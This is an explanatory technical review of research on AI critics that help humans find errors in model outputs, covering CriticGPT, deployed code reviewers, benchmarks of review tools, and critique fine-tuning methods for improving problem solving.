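To test whether the critiques helped people, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to find as many faults as they could in summaries of passages. Some contractors worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, and could adopt one with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people who deliberately included a serious flaw that was hard to spot.

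The deliberately flawed summaries provide the best evidence, because their writers knew what was wrong. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it (each figure has a margin of about 5 points). The writers also checked every other critique of their summaries. They considered 71% valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't, so readers weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. But readers with help also wrote more critiques, so these figures imply that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

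Some of the benefit may come from the instructions to read only as much of the passage as needed, which left more for the model to point out. The task was also fairly easy, taking a person about ten minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't show how much a critic helps with work that people can barely judge.

In an earlier experiment, the team tested whether critiques helped people choose the better of two answers, the judgement that training from human feedback usually relies on. Critiques written by people made the choices measurably more accurate, but the model's critiques gave only a small improvement that could be due to chance. So a critic can help people find more faults without clearly helping them make better choices.

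### Inserting bugs to make ratings reliable

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to review Python code written by ChatGPT. The team used reinforcement learning based on human ratings, the same general method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, so the critic wasn't limited to imitating what contractors would write.

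However, this method requires contractors to rate critiques accurately, which is difficult. A critique may make an obscure claim that the rater can't check, or miss a serious bug that the rater has also missed. Many programs have no serious bug, so critiques of them teach the critic little. The team therefore had contractors insert bugs into programs.

Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. They also ran an existing critic on each program three times. The critic was supposed to miss the bug at least once, though the team didn't enforce this strictly. The team updated this critic twice during the project. Much of the training data therefore consists of bugs that ChatGPT or an early version of CriticGPT had trouble finding.

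When a program has a known bug, a rater can easily check whether a critique found it. Contractors agreed much more about this than about whether a critique was complete or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug.

McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited programs from unedited ones, to check whether signs of tampering alone could reveal the inserted bugs. Small classifiers struggled, which makes a simple giveaway unlikely. Larger ones did better, but that could be because they were better at finding the bugs.

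### From ratings to a trained critic

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Does the critique point out the known bug? | Detection of a specific error |
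| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Comprehensiveness |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | Trivial complaints |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | Invented faults |
| How concise is it? | Length |
| How good is it compared with the others? | Overall helpfulness |

The separate questions are necessary because a critique can be good in one way and bad in another. For example, a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is probably more useful than one that makes two true but trivial remarks. The contractors' instructions for the overall rating were to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks.

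The team then trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings. Given a question, a program and a critique, the model outputs a number that estimates how highly a contractor would rate the critique. This number was the reward in reinforcement learning, so the contractors didn't have to rate every critique the critic wrote during training.

### Coverage and invented faults

A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to make a false or trivial complaint. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder named "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT identified this security flaw, but it also objected that the program opened files only for reading, which ignored "potential use-cases"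 such as writing. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstated the other issues.

They control this trade-off with a search that takes place after training. Each of CriticGPT's comments begins with a quotation from the program. The search makes the critic start a quotation, samples four ways to continue, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic add another quotation to each of these two, again sampling four continuations for each, and repeats this until there have been four rounds. The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. The system chooses the critique with the highest value of

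reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ determines how much each extra comment is worth. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4 (invented figures). If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search chooses the short critique. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and it chooses the long one. The user can change λ without retraining the critic. In the version that the team used for most results, critiques had four quoted passages on average.

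The search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but ChatGPT could not match CriticGPT's low rate of spurious complaints. Training therefore did more than change how often the critic objects. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value of λ is best for collecting training data, because testing each value would require a separate round of data collection.

### How much training improved the critic

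Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs. The human critiques came from contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. But ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, also caught many more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. Most of the models' advantage over people may therefore predate their training as critics.

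A comparison with ChatGPT shows the effect of training more clearly. Even without the search, CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. The team measured how the miss rate fell as models grew and estimated that matching CriticGPT by size alone would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute. They call this estimate a naive extrapolation, and it applies to the kind of bug CriticGPT was trained on.

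For natural errors, they used programs in which a contractor had already found a clear problem during ChatGPT's training. Contractors compared critiques of these programs, and a result of 50% would mean no preference:

| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |

These preferences are real but modest, with margins of two to three points. They measure error detection imperfectly, since style also affects which critique people prefer. And because a person had already spotted every problem in this set, the results provide little evidence about natural errors that people tend to miss.

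Inserted bugs are more severe on average than these natural ones and harder for people to find, and this affected what the critic learned. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural errors, partly because it had learned to leave out types of error that contractors rarely inserted. It found more natural errors, with fewer spurious complaints, than a version of ChatGPT trained on a scale closer to its own. The search raised its coverage above the full ChatGPT's.

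When McAleese and colleagues left out the inserted bugs and trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unmodified programs, the critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The team suspects that contractors agreed too little with each other when there was no known bug, which made the reward model less accurate. GPT-4 graded these critics in place of people. The test also covered only one training budget, so a much larger set of ratings might have been enough. The result still suggests that unrealistic errors can be better training material than realistic ones if people rate the critiques of them more reliably.

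CriticGPT was trained on code, but it could also find faults in other kinds of answers. The team ran it on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these reviews found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

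The comparison overstates how much a critique helps a reader, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, which were presumably worse than average. It is better evidence that CriticGPT can pick out answers worth rechecking, though about three quarters of its objections didn't substantially change the rating.

### People and critics together

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write critiques by revising ones from CriticGPT. The contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments, and less often reworded them or added their own.

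Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. Their critiques contained fewer invented faults and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted people. CriticGPT alone did not match this combination of coverage and accuracy at any search setting. The contractors apparently helped mainly by removing bad comments, which is closer to judging a critique than to finding a bug.

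People don't remove all the false comments, though. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the critic, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a fault the critic invented. It also notes that the critic was trained on short answers and on errors that a reviewer can point to in one place.

CriticGPT was meant to improve the human judgements used to train ChatGPT, and so improve ChatGPT itself. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better judgements led to a better model, because they would have had to train models with and without the critic's help, which is expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, but noted that if the critic consistently biases the ratings, the trained model may learn the bias.

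In their most direct test of human judgement, critiques didn't significantly improve contractors' choices. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and they couldn't run the code. The team suspects that the critic had too little computation. They had sampled many solutions to find correct ones, but gave the critic only one attempt at each, and used an early version without the search. Saunders and colleagues had also failed to show that model critiques improve choices between two answers, so it was still unproven in 2024 that finding faults leads to better judgements.

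### Trained reviewers in use

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into the process people use to rate ChatGPT's answers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later critic that reviews programmers' work. They write that CriticGPT, which Trębacz had also worked on, "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer critic is part of OpenAI's programming models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

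CriticGPT read a short program, while the new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run code, which matters because a change to one file may be wrong only because of what another file contains. Giving GPT-5 this access helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training as a reviewer improved the results further. The post doesn't describe the training data, so that further improvement can't be credited to human critiques or ratings.

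The team decided to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, it saves an expected 60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) minutes, which is positive when p is above 37.5%. If catching a minor fault saves only 12 minutes, p must be above about 94%. A comment that saves less than 10 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct. The best balance between misses and false alarms therefore depends on how serious the error is, so using one threshold for all comments would be a poor choice.

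OpenAI makes the opposite choice when a critic grades code during a model's training. False alarms don't take up a programmer's time there, and the critic can use extra information about what the task requires. The post therefore recommends separate critics for training and for everyday use.

By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day for outside users, and every one inside OpenAI. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This figure is a rough guide to how many comments are correct, since a programmer may ignore a valid comment or follow a mistaken one. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

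The same underlying model writes code and reviews it. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. However, these figures don't include errors that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing. In a separate test on known issues, the reviewer found fewer of the issues in Codex's code than in human code, and reducing its computation lowered its performance more on Codex's code.

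Human ratings were a problem here too. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. She also said some programmers were starting to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe. A reviewer with few false alarms may encourage this, because people come to trust it and forget that it still misses bugs.

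### Outside measurements of code reviewers

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's reviewer with competing tools by observing what programmers in public projects did after a review. A language model checked whether later changes or comments addressed each suggestion. Precision was the share of a tool's suggestions that programmers acted on, and recall was the share of all the issues programmers addressed that the tool had pointed out. The comparison excluded pull requests with no human activity after the review, which made up more than half of those reviewed.

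In the month to 20 April 2026, OpenAI's Codex reviewer had a precision of 66.1%, the fifth highest of 15 tools. Cubic had the highest, at 75.5%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 49.9%, but it still missed about half of the issues that programmers went on to address, and it wasn't among the five most precise tools. Tools still had to trade finding more issues against making unwanted comments. The combined measure of precision and recall was almost 28 points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall was lower.

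To check whether programmers' reactions reflect the accuracy of the tools' comments, experts read 150 comments without knowing how programmers had responded. They judged that 60.7% identified a real issue, so false alarms were still common two years after CriticGPT. Tools whose comments the experts judged more accurate also tended to have higher precision, with a correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks, including Greptile, which came second for precision.

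Programmers' reactions could also replace paid ratings as training data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to prefer comments that programmers had acted on to comments they had ignored. Its combined score was 6 to 9 points higher than that of a model trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. That comparison inflates the benefit, because training on swapped labels makes the model's comments worse. In the setup where the model saw the whole code change, the version trained on the real labels scored 3.3 points higher than the original model.

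### Turning human critiques into rewards

Later work suggests that imitating human critiques adds little to a model that can already critique. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics that read two answers, write a comparison and choose the better one. The researchers had 12,000 examples with human critiques and 48,000 that recorded only which answer was better. The table shows the average percentage of correct choices on seven benchmarks for two open models.

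| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| RL, rewarding correct choices | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RL, also rewarding similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| RL with the EnGRICH method | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation made one model slightly worse and the other slightly better. The RL methods in the table had more data because they also used the 48,000 examples without critiques, but their results show that the human critiques can be useful in another form. The method in the fourth row comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and did about as well as rewarding correct choices alone.

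EnGRICH uses the human critiques to learn what a good critique should mention. A stronger model first turns each human critique into a checklist. One model then learns to write such checklists for new pairs of answers, and another learns to mark each point as covered, missing or misstated. The critic gets a reward for choosing the right answer, plus a bonus proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number missing and e the number misstated. A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted the last point instead of misstating it, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75. The critic therefore has a reason not to guess. But the formula has no penalty for an invented fault unrelated to the checklist, so it only partly addresses the problem that CriticGPT's raters recorded as "fake problems".

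The bonus improved the critiques as well as the choices. Among Gemma's correct choices, 17.1% came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% when Li and colleagues removed the bonus. GPT-5.5 judged the critiques' reliability by comparing them with human ones. However, the seven benchmarks don't measure whether a model can find an error in a single answer, which is a different task from choosing the better of two.

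The quality of the human critiques matters too. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators correct a model's description of a video by writing a critique that must lead the model to the right final description. The critique therefore has to identify every error and explain how to fix it. This provides a practical check on each critique as the annotator writes it, which the rating scheme for CriticGPT lacked.

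Li and colleagues also ran a small version of the test that McAleese and colleagues had considered too expensive. They used their critics as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small assistant model. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the assistant scored 84.8 before training, 83.7 after training with a critic that had learned only from correct choices, and 87.1 after training with the EnGRICH critic. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the corresponding scores were 15.2, 19.2 and 21.4. In this setting, a better critic produced a better assistant, but the critic replaced human raters instead of helping them, so the effect of giving raters a critic remains unmeasured.

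## What is critique fine-tuning, and how far does it improve problem solving?

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) trains a model to write critiques in order to make it better at solving problems, whereas CriticGPT was meant to find errors. In its first test, CFT raised a small mathematics model's average score from 37.8 to 57.1, while training on solutions from the same teacher model that wrote the critiques raised it to 50.4. Later tests on other models showed smaller gains and sometimes losses. None of these scores measure critic skill, because a CFT model answers test questions directly, without writing a critique.

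The abbreviation CFT also stands for critical-token fine-tuning, a method that involves no critiques. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains a model on correct solutions, but only on the words that would make the solution fail if replaced.

### How the method works

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) began with 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites. About 65% are mathematics questions, and the rest range from physics to business. Each question came with an answer that older language models had extracted from the website and tidied up, without checking whether it was right. GPT-4o then wrote a short critique of each answer, ending with a verdict on whether it was correct. It judged about 56% of the answers right.

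One of the questions asks how mitosis, a form of cell division, helps to maintain life. The answer lists growth, tissue repair, replacing old cells and reproduction, which it says includes producing eggs and sperm by mitosis. In its critique, GPT-4o marks most of this as correct but points out that eggs and sperm come from meiosis, a different kind of division, and concludes that the answer is wrong. The model being trained receives the question and the flawed answer as input and learns to reproduce the critique.

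If x is the question, y the answer and c the critique, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

log P(c | x, y; θ),

added up over all the examples. In SFT, the corresponding quantity is log P(s | x; θ), where s is a solution. The flawed answer y appears only in the input, so CFT doesn't teach the model to write such answers itself. This lets it use material that would be harmful in SFT. Training Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce the original WebInstruct answers lowered its average score from 37.4 to 20.2, but training it on critiques of those answers raised the score to 48.6.

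The model goes through the data once, in batches of 512, which means fewer than 100 updates. This took about an hour on eight GPUs. At test time, the model receives a question and solves it in the ordinary way.

### The first results

Wang, Yue and Chen compared CFT with SFT on three sets of 50,000 answers: the original answers, answers that GPT-4o judged correct, and GPT-4o's own solutions. The last set gives the fairest comparison because it has the same questions and the same teacher model as CFT. The table shows average scores on six tests: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Minerva-Math (university-level science problems), and the 2024 AIME and 2023 AMC, two American school competitions. It leaves out SFT on the original answers, which produced the worst models.

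| Model | Untrained | SFT on answers judged correct | SFT on GPT-4o's solutions | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

CFT beat the best SFT result by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points on the three models. About 40% of the 6.7-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from one test, Minerva-Math, where CFT scored 42.3 and SFT on GPT-4o's solutions scored 25.7. The lead averaged 4.7 points on the other five tests and was only 0.9 on GSM8K. The 10.4-point lead on Qwen2.5-7B partly reflects how badly SFT worked on that model. Training on GPT-4o's solutions lowered its GSM8K score from 85.4 to 77.4.

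The researchers also compared their best model with SimpleRL, a version of the same Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. On five tests, CFT averaged 50.2 and SimpleRL 50.9, but CFT training took 8 GPU hours and SimpleRL training took 1,152. The 8 hours don't include the computation GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques.

Further experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed one part of the recipe at a time:

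| Training material | Average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's critiques of the WebInstruct answers | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the model's own answers | 55.1 |
| Shorter critiques | 55.2 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker teacher | 52.0 |
| Critiques mixed with 50,000 solutions from AceMath | 54.8 |
| Critiques first, then the AceMath solutions | 51.6 |
| The AceMath solutions alone | 49.7 |

Length explains little of the lead over SFT. Critiques are usually longer than solutions and so give a model more text to learn from, but a model trained on critiques about as long as the solutions still scored 55.2. The result for the weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini, is harder to interpret. Wang, Yue and Chen compare the 52.0 from training on its critiques with the 40.4 from SFT on answers judged correct, but they don't report SFT on its own solutions, so the gain could come from the teacher's knowledge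 as much as from the critique format.

They conclude from the mixed results that learning to imitate solutions may conflict with learning to critique. The evidence from training on solutions and critiques together is thin, because more than half of the fall from 57.1 to 54.8 comes from the two competitions, where the model got one fewer AIME question and two fewer AMC questions right.

The source of the questions made less difference to CFT than to SFT. SFT on the original answers gave an average of 35.1 with WebInstruct, and 37.5 and 47.3 with two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath. CFT gave averages of 57.1, 53.3 and 53.2 respectively. Its advantage was 22 points with WebInstruct, where the original answers were poor, and 6 points with NuminaMath, where they were better.

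### Weak points in the evidence

Some of these tests have very few questions. The AIME has 30, so each is worth 3.3 points on that test and more than half a point on the six-test average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.0 on the AIME after CFT and 13.3 after SFT on GPT-4o's solutions, a difference of two questions. Wang, Yue and Chen warn that randomness strongly affects scores on this test.

They also saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that scored highest on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Since MATH is one of the six tests, this inflates the reported scores. They chose the SFT models the same way, so this distorts the comparison between methods less than it distorts the scores.

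When the researchers inspected 50 of the critiques, about 20% had inaccuracies, such as a missed error or a false objection. One critique marked (−5 ± i√4191)/86 as correct for the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5, but the correct roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. The paper's correction, (−25 ± 5i√213)/86, is also wrong, because it keeps an arithmetic slip from the original answer. These inaccuracies didn't prevent the gains in problem solving, but they would be a serious fault in material meant to train a reliable critic.

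### A test by researchers with a rival method

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tested CFT on two other models, using 100,000 WebInstruct questions and open models as teachers. They were promoting their own method, so they had less reason to get the best results from CFT. The table shows averages on five mathematics tests.

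| Model | Untrained | SFT on the teacher's solutions | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.7 | 41.5 |
| S1.1-3B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.9 |

The paper gives 35.4 as the average for the untrained S1.1-3B, but the model's five scores average 39.7, so CFT made it slightly worse. SFT on solutions did better than CFT on both models. When trained on GPT-4o's original critiques, Llama scored 43.5, about the same as with SFT, and it scored 4.5 points higher than with SFT on three tests of general reasoning.

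Training on those critiques also lowered Llama's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 76.9 to 55.6. Wang, Yue and Chen had reported that CFT improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same test, from about 27% to 34%. The two results are compatible because the Qwen model had no prior training in following instructions, so it had little of that ability to lose. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute Llama's decline to the training objective, which teaches the model to produce critiques when users want answers.

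CFT's results also depend on the training settings. In one comparison, its average score fell from 39.3 to 30.1 when the team increased the learning rate (the size of each update) fivefold. Wang, Yue and Chen had used the higher rate, but with batches eight times as large. Better tuning might therefore have narrowed the gap between CFT and SFT.

The original result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B held up when Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested the CFT model released by its developers. That model averaged 48.9 on five tests, compared with 27.8 without CFT. CFT clearly improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the size of the improvement doesn't carry over to other models.

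### One problem instead of 50,000

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), two of whom helped develop CFT, reduced the 50,000 questions to one in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*. In the problem that worked best, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, and the solver has to find the speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet.

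Ten open models each wrote ten solutions, and seven stronger models critiqued every solution. The team removed critiques that were incorrect or inconsistent, then kept 600 of the rest as training examples. At least one incorrect critique remained after this filtering, and it is the example printed in the paper. The solution it reviews gives a speed of 12, but the correct speed is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7. In checking the answer, the critique miscalculates 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32 instead of 27 and declares the solution completely correct.

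The researchers trained four models this way and compared them with models trained with SFT on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, SFT on about 40,900 examples, or reinforcement learning on one problem. The averages cover six mathematics tests. Figures in brackets come from Hochlehnert and colleagues' more thorough evaluation of the untrained models.

| Model | Untrained | SFT, one problem | SFT, full set | RL, one problem | CFT, one problem |
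|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 (25.0) | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 (32.2) | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | not tested | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |

The evaluation was better than in the first CFT study because the team chose among saved versions of the model using separate problems and ran each of the three smallest tests 32 times. But with the revised score of 32.2 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain falls from 14.9 points to 10.0, so about a third of the apparent improvement came from underestimating the untrained model. On the 2024 AIME, the untrained model's revised score of 20.7 is higher than the trained model's 18.8.

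The 42.2 score also comes from the best of four problems. The other three gave 36.3, 37.9 and 38.7, so the four average 38.8, still 6.6 points above the revised starting score. The sail problem was of medium difficulty, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned credit on about half its attempts. Wang, Nie and colleagues suggest that such problems produce a useful mix of right and wrong solutions to critique. Variety among the solutions also helped, since solutions from a single model gave only 37.6 or 38.7.

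Critique fine-tuning on one problem took about 5 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning on one problem took more than 120. Reported results were mixed for models already strong at reasoning, so the method seems to work best on models that have had little training after pre-training.

### Reasoning models that critique themselves

Self-Critique Fine-Tuning (SCFT) adapts CFT to models that already reason at length, and needs no teacher model. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a model answer mathematics problems and then critique its own answers. They kept only the critiques that ended with the correct answer, whether or not the original answer was right. They then trained the same model to reproduce these critiques, including the long chain of thought before each conclusion.

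As a control, they trained the model on an equal number of its own correct solutions, a method they call self-distillation. The table shows averages on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, with 16 attempts at each problem. The models are the versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Model size | Untrained | Its own solutions | Its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
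| 7 billion | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points, 2.6 more than it gained from its own solutions. The smallest model gained almost nothing, and the researchers suggest it may lack the capacity to learn from its critiques. A second 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, rose only from 47.2 to 47.3.

Ordinary CFT harmed these models. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the short critiques made for WebInstruct, its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 55.6 to 44.8. The model had learned to solve hard problems by reasoning at length, and the short critiques probably taught it to stop early. This may also help explain the mixed results of one-problem CFT on strong reasoners.

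The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher. Training on R1's critiques gave a score of 60.2 on the 2024 AIME, the same as training on the model's own critiques, and training on R1's solutions gave 59.2. When both the critiques and the solutions contained long reasoning, training on critiques scored one point higher.

### Coding agents that explain their own attempts

The most recent variant applies the idea to agents that repair software. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls it retrospection-only fine-tuning (ROFT). An agent based on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, tries to fix a bug in a real project, with up to 100 rounds of reading files, editing and running commands. After it receives a summary of what it did, its proposed fix and the test results, it writes a short paragraph that names an important assumption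 or decision, weighs the evidence for it, corrects it if necessary, and states when the lesson applies.

In one successful attempt, the agent fixed a testing tool that kept old records after a failed test. According to the agent's retrospection, the tool normally deletes the records during a final check but skips this check after an error, so deleting them on exit was the right decision.

Training covers only the retrospection and the reasoning that leads up to it, so the agent never learns to reproduce its actions directly. Each update uses 64 attempts, including both failures and successes, with up to four retrospections of each. The updated agent then attempts new tasks, so the training data changes as the agent improves, whereas the CFT and SCFT data stay fixed during training.

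After 20 updates, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, had risen from 44.2% to 49.2%. Light and colleagues also adapted earlier methods to the same agent:

| Method | What the agent learns from | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 44.2% |
| CFT | Critiques by GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model | 46.0% |
| SCFT | Its own critiques followed by successful new attempts | 46.8% |
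| Simple self-distillation | Its own attempts, including failures | 47.0% |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | Rewards for successful attempts | 48.0% |
| ROFT | Its own retrospections | 49.2% |

The ranking of the trained agents is uncertain because each attempted the 500 tasks only once. A score near 48% therefore has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and ROFT leads GRPO by six tasks, or 1.2 points. Self-distillation gained 2.8 points without any critiques, more than half of ROFT's gain. CFT gained only 1.8 points despite its much stronger teacher. Light and colleagues suspect that an agent learns less from explanations it didn't write. In line with this, their method scored 47.4% when the untrained model wrote the retrospections.

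On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more complex tasks, the untrained agent scored 23.9% and the one trained with GRPO scored 25.3%. ROFT's score is listed as 26.8% in the paper's abstract but 29.0% in the body. The higher figure matches the reported count of 212 solved tasks out of 731. ROFT also trained the agent faster, reaching 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 1.3 hours, while GRPO needed 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%.

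### Why training on critiques improves solving

For the Qwen models of 2025, CFT probably mostly draws out abilities the models already had from pre-training. On the five tests that both studies used, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.2 after CFT on 50,000 questions and 47.7 after CFT on the sail problem alone. The comparison is rough because the teachers and evaluations differed, but the larger set of questions seems to have added little. On Minerva-Math, which tests university-level science, the sail problem alone raised the score from 17.3 to 40.4. A single exercise on proportionality can't teach a model that science, so the model must have learned most of it beforehand.

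Wang, Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern in logic problems. In one of their tests, the model has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun such as "they" refers to. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 5.0% on this test before CFT, 24.2% after CFT on a problem from the same test, and 28.3% after CFT on a problem about calculating times and dates. The unrelated problem helped more, which suggests that CFT mainly teaches something other than the skill needed for its training problem.

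The same researchers cite a similar result from reinforcement learning, in which Rulin Shao and colleagues found that random or incorrect rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models but didn't help models from other families. A large gain on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that a training method teaches anything new. CFT may partly draw out ordinary habits, such as working step by step and giving the final answer in the expected form, since a better evaluation alone raised the untrained model's score by 5 points.

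The explanation that training only draws out existing ability is less convincing for ROFT. To test whether an agent could learn tasks beyond its reach, Light and colleagues trained it on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, it solved one of them in 1.75% of attempts and another in 3.29%. However, an agent with a 1.75% success rate would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so the untrained agent may already have been able to solve these tasks occasionally. A better example is a task that the agent could already solve, but had solved only twice in 64 attempts. It became much more reliable with training, succeeding in 12% of attempts after 40 updates and about 16% after 100.

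The content of the retrospections also matters. When the researchers asked for retrospections about more direct ways to solve a task, the agent's later attempts became about 12% shorter, though nothing in training penalised length. If training only brought out the agent's existing abilities in general, that wouldn't explain why the agent changed in the direction the retrospections described.

Another possible explanation is that critiques contain solutions, which would make CFT partly a form of SFT. In the one-problem study, the teachers were told to give a correct solution whenever the answer was wrong. SCFT goes further by keeping only critiques that reach the correct answer, and Light and colleagues point out that these can include whole corrected derivations.

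If this were the main reason, training on the solutions themselves should work as well. It did for the Llama model and S1.1-3B, and nearly did with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.7 points higher when trained on GPT-4o's critiques than on GPT-4o's solutions. In the one-problem study, the model scored 42.2 after training on critiques and 22.9 after training on correct solutions, which was lower than before training. This study's setup favours critiques, though, because they respond to 100 different solutions, while every SFT example has the same question as its input. A model can easily overfit to a single question repeated 600 times.

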